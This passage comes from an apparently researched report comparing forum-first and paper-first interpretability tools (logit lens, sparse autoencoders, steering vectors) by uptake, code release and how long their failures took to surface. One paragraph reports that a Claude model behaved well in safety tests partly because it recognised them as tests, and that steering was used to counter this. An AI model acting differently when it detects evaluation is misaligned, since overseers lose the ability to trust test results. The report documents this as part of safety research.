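The compilers also looked for links between the safety papers and known safety organisations, training programs or funders, and confirmed one for only about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a confirmed link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers they could check for 2026. The compilers will have missed some links, but most people who write safety papers now probably work outside the groups that read the forums most. A post that reaches only forum readers therefore reaches a shrinking share of the people who might use a tool.

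### TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia

Software helps people use a tool whether they first heard of it from a post or a paper. Three projects have been especially important. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda started in 2022, lets researchers read and change the activations of GPT-style models. SAELens, which Joseph Bloom started, is a library for training and studying SAEs. Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin started, is a website for browsing a model's features without writing code.

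In August 2025, SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects, listed about 2,000 stars for TransformerLens on the code-sharing site GitHub and 626 for nnsight, a similar library from an academic team. A star is a public bookmark, so it indicates interest rather than use. TransformerLens was about three years old and nnsight between one and two, so they had gained stars at fairly similar rates. If stars are any guide, TransformerLens's roots in the forum community neither held it back nor gave it a large advantage.

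A Google DeepMind paper gives better evidence of Neuronpedia's use. The team trained SAEs for the Gemma 2 models and released them as Gemma Scope. The paper's abstract, which appears on Neel Nanda's page in the ACL's online archive, refers readers to Neuronpedia for an interactive demonstration. One of the largest AI companies was therefore relying on an outside website to present its research. But this is a single case, and Nanda has close ties to the forums, so it is weak evidence of how many academics use the site.

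The logit lens has spread through software too. Wang's toolkit and Ecco both include it, and it is one of the displays in an interactive tool that Meta researchers presented at an ACL conference in 2024. Someone can use the lens there without reading the original post, and may not think to cite it.

### Did shared code do the work?

Code released with the posts may explain some of the uptake that people credit to blogging. The logit lens and activation addition came with notebooks and had outside users within months, while the first SAE report had no code and spread slowly at first. Yun's dictionary paper had public code but few users, so shared code seems to help mainly people who already want a tool.

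Any of these authors could have attached the same notebook to a preprint, but posting on a blog made it available earlier, by about three months in the case of activation addition. If code matters a lot to uptake, this early access is probably one of the best arguments for posting on a blog first.

Several studies have compared papers with and without code. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) covers papers from five leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2025. Those with official public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as those without. The paper presents this only as a correlation, since well-funded teams, for example, may find it easier both to prepare code and to attract readers.

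In 2023, Goyal and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar papers. They estimated that citation rates were about 20% higher after authors created a GitHub repository, according to *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026). The two studies used different samples, so their figures aren't directly comparable. If both figures applied to the same papers, code would explain only about a fifth of the raw difference, and matching probably doesn't account for all differences in quality.

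Other evidence points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, found that the top 1% of NeurIPS papers by citations consistently had open code, but looking only at the most successful papers has the same weakness as looking only at famous tools. They also found that the share of papers with code at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at the machine learning, robotics and control conferences they studied.

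*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) used a statistical model to separate how several features of machine learning papers relate to citation rates. Papers with code had higher citation rates, and so did papers whose results other people had reproduced. But the model explained only 31% of the variation, and diagrams that explain the intuition behind a method were associated with *fewer* citations. Such diagrams probably don't reduce citations, so the link between code and citations may not be causal either.

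All four studies cover papers, so they can't show how much a post benefits from having code. They also measure citations, and most people who ran nostalgebraist's notebook didn't cite it. Code could help posts more than these figures suggest, but nobody has measured this.

### Preprints before peer review

Publishing a preprint before peer review is the closest thing to an early forum post that researchers have studied on a large scale. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether it changes a paper's chance of acceptance. They used ICLR because it also publishes the papers it rejects. They matched each of 1,486 papers posted on arXiv before the review deadline with a similar paper that had not been posted by then, using 18 characteristics, including topic, length and the authors' previous citations.

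They couldn't match papers on quality, so they used later citations to adjust for it. This assumes that quality affects both acceptance and citations, but that early posting affects only acceptance:

*effect = (A₁ − C₁) − (A₀ − C₀)*

Here *A₁* is the share of early-posted papers that the conference accepted, and *C₁* is the share that later became highly cited. *A₀* and *C₀* are the same shares for the other papers. Suppose the conference accepts 50% of the early papers and 40% of the others, and 35% of the early papers and 27% of the others become highly cited. The raw gap in acceptance is 10 percentage points, but the estimated effect is (50 − 35) − (40 − 27) = 2 percentage points.

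In the real data, the estimate was about 10 points before the adjustment for quality. After the adjustment, it was below 4 points in seven of nine versions of the analysis and not statistically significant in four of the nine. The researchers found no evidence that well-known authors or institutions benefited more than others.

This is mildly reassuring for people who want to post first and write a paper later. Like a preprint, a forum post can reveal who wrote an anonymous submission, but that doesn't seem to change the outcome much. However, the study covers only finished papers at one conference. A referee who remembered a rough interim report might be less forgiving.

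The study is much less informative about uptake. Within three years of first appearing, the early papers had about 2.13 times as many citations as their matches. Elazar and colleagues assume that early posting doesn't itself bring in citations, so they have to attribute this gap to quality or some other hidden difference. If early posting does win readers, part of the gap is the effect that would matter for interpretability tools. They acknowledge that the assumption can't be checked and call for a randomised trial.

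In *Releasing a preprint is associated with more attention and citations*, Fu and Hughey (2019) compared citations for 74,239 articles from 39 life science journals, 5,405 of which had first appeared as preprints on bioRxiv, the main preprint site for biology. After adjusting for publication date, subfield and several facts about the authors, they found that articles with preprints had 36% more citations (95% confidence interval 30% to 42%). They compared articles within the same journal, which removes some of the effect of prestige.

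Half of the preprints came out at least 174 days before the article. If longer availability alone explained the citations, articles with a longer head start should have more of them, but Fu and Hughey found no such association. This counts against the idea that every extra month helps, though articles that took longer to get through review may have been weaker. Fu and Hughey warn that their data can't show cause and effect, because researchers may be more likely to release preprints of their better work.

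The result may not hold in other fields. According to *Preprint policies across journals and publishers in ecology and evolutionary biology*, research in clinical medicine found no significant difference in citations during the first two years. Forum posts are also harder to find in academic indexes than preprints, so the benefit of posting on a forum is probably smaller than 36% among academics, even if that whole figure is an effect of early release.

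Newer studies suggest that the lack of peer review is not the main obstacle. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) found that, at the peak, nearly 19% of the journal articles in its sample cited at least one preprint that had gone through no curation. But citation inequality is "stronger in preprints than journals", according to the title of *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025). If the same is true of forum posts, a few famous ones could be cited heavily while early release did little for the rest.

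An early start may also matter for later success. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) found that a paper's early citations predict its later ones much better than its venue does. Its model placed papers with ten or more early citations in the top quarter. This fits Brauner's argument that citations lead to more citations but doesn't prove it, since good papers are cited both early and late.

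### Promotion on social media

Early release can help only if people notice it. In *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly share new machine learning papers with their large followings on Twitter, now X. About half of the papers they shared had been on arXiv for less than a day.

The researchers matched each shared paper with another from the same year and venue, on a similar topic and by authors of similar standing:

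| Who shared the paper | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, matched papers |
|---|---|---|
| AK | 24 | 14 |
| Komatsuzaki | 31 | 12 |

Referees' scores, where available, were about the same for both groups. The researchers then used these scores to adjust for hidden differences, much as Elazar and colleagues had used citations. The estimated effect shrank but stayed positive in every version of the analysis.

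This is fairly good evidence that the papers were not simply better in the referees' judgement. But the two influencers may be good at picking papers that people were about to get excited about anyway. Weissburg and colleagues also mention randomised trials outside machine learning that found no significant effect of tweeting. Those trials used accounts with far fewer followers, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

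Promotion might help a forum post just as much, and a popular Twitter thread certainly helped Nanda's grokking post. But the researchers chose these two influencers partly because they share new arXiv preprints, and identified the papers through links to arXiv and Hugging Face's paper pages. People who routinely share preprints can bring a new one to academics' attention, while forum writers usually have to find another way to get academics to look at their posts.

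## Later tests of the tools and how long errors went uncorrected

Early attention is only useful if the tool works. Critics claim that faults in blog-first tools come out late. One way to check this is to measure the correction lag, the time between a tool's first publication and the first widely available report that it failed at one of its main uses.

### The logit lens on newer models

In May 2021, nostalgebraist became the first person to report a serious failure of the logit lens, in a second notebook that showed the plain method failing on GPT-Neo. This was nine months after the original post but only about two months after GPT-Neo came out, so no referee in 2020 could have asked for the test.

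Many academics probably learned of the problem only in March 2023, 22 months after the notebook, when Nora Belrose and seven colleagues released *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In their tests, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, it often returned the input token in more than half of the layers.

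They also found a subtler fault when they averaged the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities over many texts. For most layers of the GPT-Neo model, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens typically gave a token only 1/16 to 1/32 of the probability the model finally gave it. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

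If this bias makes the lens always understate the probability of a comma at layer 10, a higher probability at layer 20 doesn't show that the model's prediction has changed.

Belrose and colleagues corrected the bias by training a small adjustment for each layer:

*pₗ = softmax(W · norm(Aₗ · hₗ + bₗ))*

The list *bₗ* represents what the remaining layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix *Aₗ* translates between the coordinates of layer *l* and those of the last layer. Training adjusts only *Aₗ* and *bₗ*, not the model, to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the final ones. If *Aₗ* changes nothing and *bₗ* is zero, the formula is the same as nostalgebraist's.

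The tuned lens was tested on models with up to 20 billion parameters, using 16.4 million tokens for each. It was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. Its drawback is that a lens has to be trained for every model, although one trained on Llama also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model derived from it.

The long wait probably did little damage. Only a handful of papers had used the logit lens by then, and Alammar had applied it to a model in the GPT-2 family, on which it works best.

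### SAEs and untrained models

Researchers first tested SAEs mostly by checking whether a language model could describe their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether a good score on such a test means that the SAE has found something the model learned. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on these randomized models and compared them with SAEs for the original models. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

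In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained one, even though a network that has learned nothing should have no learned concepts. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the scoring procedure itself was not broken.

They then measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

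*entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *i*. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose through the layers in trained models but not in random ones, which suggests that SAEs find more abstract features in trained models, a difference the usual scores don't show.

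The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title attributes the problem to the metrics, which fits the evidence better.

Another early test turned out to be too easy. In 2022, Conjecture's SAEs recovered nearly all the known features in artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in a newer artificial test, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong directions, as Sharkey and his co-authors had feared.

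### SAEs and simpler tools

In September 2024, 21 months after the first SAE post, Chaudhary and Geiger released a preprint testing whether SAE features could separate GPT-2's representations of a city's country and its continent. The features did little better, if at all, than ordinary neurons. This appears to be the first serious failure on a practical task. Three more negative results followed in the first three months of 2025.

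The broadest of these tests was *AxBench*, a benchmark from Stanford (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AxBench* took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature labels for two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples and a set of test examples, some of them deliberately confusing. The benchmark then tested how well each method could detect the concept in text and make Gemma work it into answers to unrelated instructions.

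A judge model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three points, which the researchers combined as follows:

*score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)*

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method gets no credit for fluent text that leaves the concept out.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
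|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

Bad labels seem to explain much of the SAEs' poor performance at detection, since using the training examples to choose features raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words scored nearly as high, and choosing better features did not improve steering.

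Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for situations where SAEs should have an advantage, such as detecting a concept under difficult conditions. SAEs sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. SAEs also looked promising for finding flaws in datasets until the researchers got similar results with simpler tools.

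Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their negative results as a post in March 2025. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of a Gemma 2 model. The harmful requests included jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), and some harmless requests looked dangerous, such as one to count the words in a harmful text. The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and ran the hardest test on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with new jailbreaks.

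A linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, scored 0.999 out of 1 on the new prompts. Probes based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, but they scored distinctly lower than the linear probe on the new prompts. The SAE's reconstruction of the activations also lacked some useful information. A linear probe using the reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, or 0.039 lower after the team had trained the SAE further on chat data.

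The team cut back its basic research on SAEs and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

### Defences of SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They collected posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users tag their questions, and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a particular tag. They kept the 50 best matches that also seemed able to influence the output, and chose a steering strength for each. With these features, SAEs came close to LoRA's reference score on AxBench, though prompting still did better.

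This shows that some SAE features steer well if someone picks them carefully. But the new test was easier, because Jørgensen and Hansen used their method to choose the concepts, while Wu's team fixed them in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu's team describes choosing one for each concept.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what the DeepMind experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that work better on new data, because that depends on whether a few concepts are enough for the task. He thought the result should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general more than of SAEs. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that several failed applications and known defects, such as missing features, had changed his mind. He argued that good uses would be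 easier to find if SAEs were a great advance.

Marks thinks interpretability is most promising where nobody has the data to isolate an unwanted concept. He and his colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender to predict people's professions, without any examples labelled by gender. He conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than they had thought.

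The strongest argument for SAEs is that they can find things nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing the data also helped the linear probe, which then beat the SAE. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called SAEs "pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses but said they lost to simpler tools when he already knew the concept he wanted. The failures are therefore in the uses that researchers can test most easily, and SAEs may still be worth using for exploration.

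### Steering across different inputs

In July 2024, 14 months after the activation addition post, Daniel Tan and colleagues released a study of how reliably steering vectors work. They made the vectors from many pairs of prompts, as in contrastive activation addition, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about dozens of behaviours. For each question, they measured how much the gap between the logits of the two answers changed as they increased the vector's strength.

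The effect of steering varied widely between questions, which the average did not show. For some behaviours, steering pushed the model the wrong way on nearly half the questions. In an invented example, a vector that raises the gap by 3 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 2 on the other 40% still produces an average gain of 1. Some vectors had also picked up accidental patterns, such as a preference for the answer labelled "A". Many vectors worked in new contexts, but for several behaviours, a reasonable change to the prompt made steering fail.

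Researchers also hadn't compared steering with enough alternatives, a complaint Wu's team credits to two works from 2024, including the forum post *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs*. One method in AxBench steers with the difference between average activations, much like contrastive activation addition. It beat SAEs but scored about a quarter as much as prompting. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following its instructions.

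Steering can still be useful where prompting fails. According to Nanda, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in safety tests partly because it had detected they were tests. The researchers subtracted the difference between activations for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and the tests became informative again. The method was nearly the same as the one in the 2023 post.

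### Corrections of methods that began as papers

The delays of 14 to 21 months for steering and SAEs may seem long, but several well-known methods that began as papers waited longer.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones and drew the maps again. A map that explains what the classifier learned should change completely, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method from December 2014, barely changed. Plain gradient maps passed the test. Heap and colleagues cite this work as a model for their own test of SAEs.

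Attention weights show how much a model draws on each word. Researchers had treated high weights as explanations since Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention for translation in September 2014. In February 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights often led to the same prediction. That year, Yuval Pinter and Wiegreffe, who later co-wrote the history of mechanistic interpretability, replied that the original weights could still be meaningful even if other weights were possible.

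Probes had a similar problem. Alain and Bengio popularised linear probes in October 2016, and researchers often took a probe's high accuracy as evidence that a model represented something like grammar. But a probe can also learn the task by itself. In September 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed giving each word a random label and training a second probe on those:

*selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels*

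In an invented example, a probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels has a selectivity of only 4 points, so the 97% is weak evidence about the model. Zhang and Bowman had given a partial warning in 2018, when they compared trained networks with untrained ones.

Corrections came faster for ROME, the 2022 method for editing facts. In January 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that finding where a model stores a fact does not reveal the best place to change it, which called into question how ROME's researchers had chosen where to edit. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda explained the method's main weakness, which is that an edit seems to drown out the old fact instead of replacing it. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model may answer "Rome" if someone mentions the tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born.

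| Tool | First publication | First serious failure report | Where the report appeared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | August 2020, post | May 2021, nostalgebraist | Notebook | 9 months |
| SAEs | December 2022, post | September 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger | Preprint | 21 months |
| Activation addition | May 2023, post | July 2024, Tan and colleagues | Preprint, later NeurIPS | 14 months |
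| Guided backpropagation | December 2014, preprint | October 2018, Adebayo and colleagues | Preprint, later NeurIPS | 46 months |
| Attention as explanation | September 2014, preprint | February 2019, Jain and Wallace | Preprint, later a language conference | 53 months |
| Linear probes | October 2016, preprint | September 2019, Hewitt and Liang | Preprint, later a language conference | 35 months |
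| ROME | February 2022, preprint | January 2023, Hase and colleagues | Preprint, later NeurIPS | 11 months |

The average lag is about 15 months for tools that began as posts and 36 months for tools that began as papers. For people who missed nostalgebraist's notebook, the lag for the logit lens was 31 months, and using that figure raises the average for posts to 22 months.

This does not show that posting leads to faster correction. The three longest lags began between 2014 and 2016, when far fewer people studied language models, and ROME, the only paper from the same period as the forum tools, had a lag much like theirs. The dates also involve judgement. For example, Bahdanau and colleagues were mainly trying to improve translation, and people only gradually began to rely on attention as an explanation. With seven famous methods, we can say only that there is no sign that faults in the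 forum tools stayed hidden longer.

### Whether peer review found the faults

None of the faults in the table came to light because a referee stopped a paper. Referees accepted papers on attention and ROME before anyone had published the main criticisms. The reviewed SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues also had plenty of expert readers, and its acknowledgements thank the OpenAI team behind the scoring method for advice and seven people for comments on earlier versions. Yet Anthropic's unreviewed article was the one that included a comparison with a randomly initialised model. Heap and colleagues found the problem only by repeating that comparison on larger models.

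Referees can only ask for tests they think of, and most of these failures involved a new model, a stronger baseline or a control that nobody had yet thought to apply. Referees may have stopped other faulty tools, which would be missing from the table because they never became well known.

Preparing a paper seems to do more to correct errors than the review itself. Kantamneni's team had published a more positive forum post a few months before its paper. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called their new results "substantially more negative" and explained that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. The work for the paper corrected the first post, but anyone who read only that post got the wrong impression. Turner's team likewise withdrew its claim to the best results when it prepared a version for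 ICLR.

But insisting on a paper can delay a correction. Without the forum, Smith and colleagues might have shared their negative results later or only privately. A post can also be easy to overlook. In the discussion with Marks, another commenter recalled testing simple baselines during the MATS program in 2023 and finding that subtracting the average activations of two groups of examples worked well for both detection and steering. AxBench later found the same on a larger scale. The 2023 results appeared in a forum post and in one figure of the representation engineering paper. In hindsight, the commenter thought a separate paper might have helped. If so, SAE researchers could have had a strong baseline more than a year before AxBench.

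One of AxBench's creators has complained that researchers gave little weight to negative results until insiders began to report them too. AxBench and the DeepMind post came out two months apart, so it's hard to tell which changed people's minds. But if the complaint is right, errors went uncorrected less because there were no referees than because the community paid too little attention to outsiders.

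### How much follow-up work was wasted

A fair measure of a tool's benefit would leave out any work that its faults spoiled:

*useful uptake = total use − use that people had to discard*

The second term is probably close to zero for the logit lens. It is also small for activation addition, since most of the early projects were quick experiments.

SAEs required far more resources. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work on the subject full time. If that many had worked on it from Anthropic's article in October 2023 until AxBench in January 2025, the total would be about 63 to 125 person-years. The true figure is probably lower because the field was still growing. Training the Gemma Scope SAEs also took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

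Nobody knows how much of this was wasted. Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was mostly trying to improve scores that might not have measured anything useful. But the same research produced SAEs that other people could use for exploration and critics could test. Heap's and Wu's teams used SAEs too, so a simple count of users includes the people who found the faults.

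Little of the waste should be attributed to the first SAE post. Most researchers took up SAEs after Anthropic's article, which would probably have come out without the post. If the post sped up both adoption and correction, it may not have added any waste. If it sped up only adoption, it wasted at most a few extra months of work by the small group active in early 2023. For a dozen people and Sharkey's upper estimate of four months, that is four person-years, less than a tenth of the lower estimate for the whole field.
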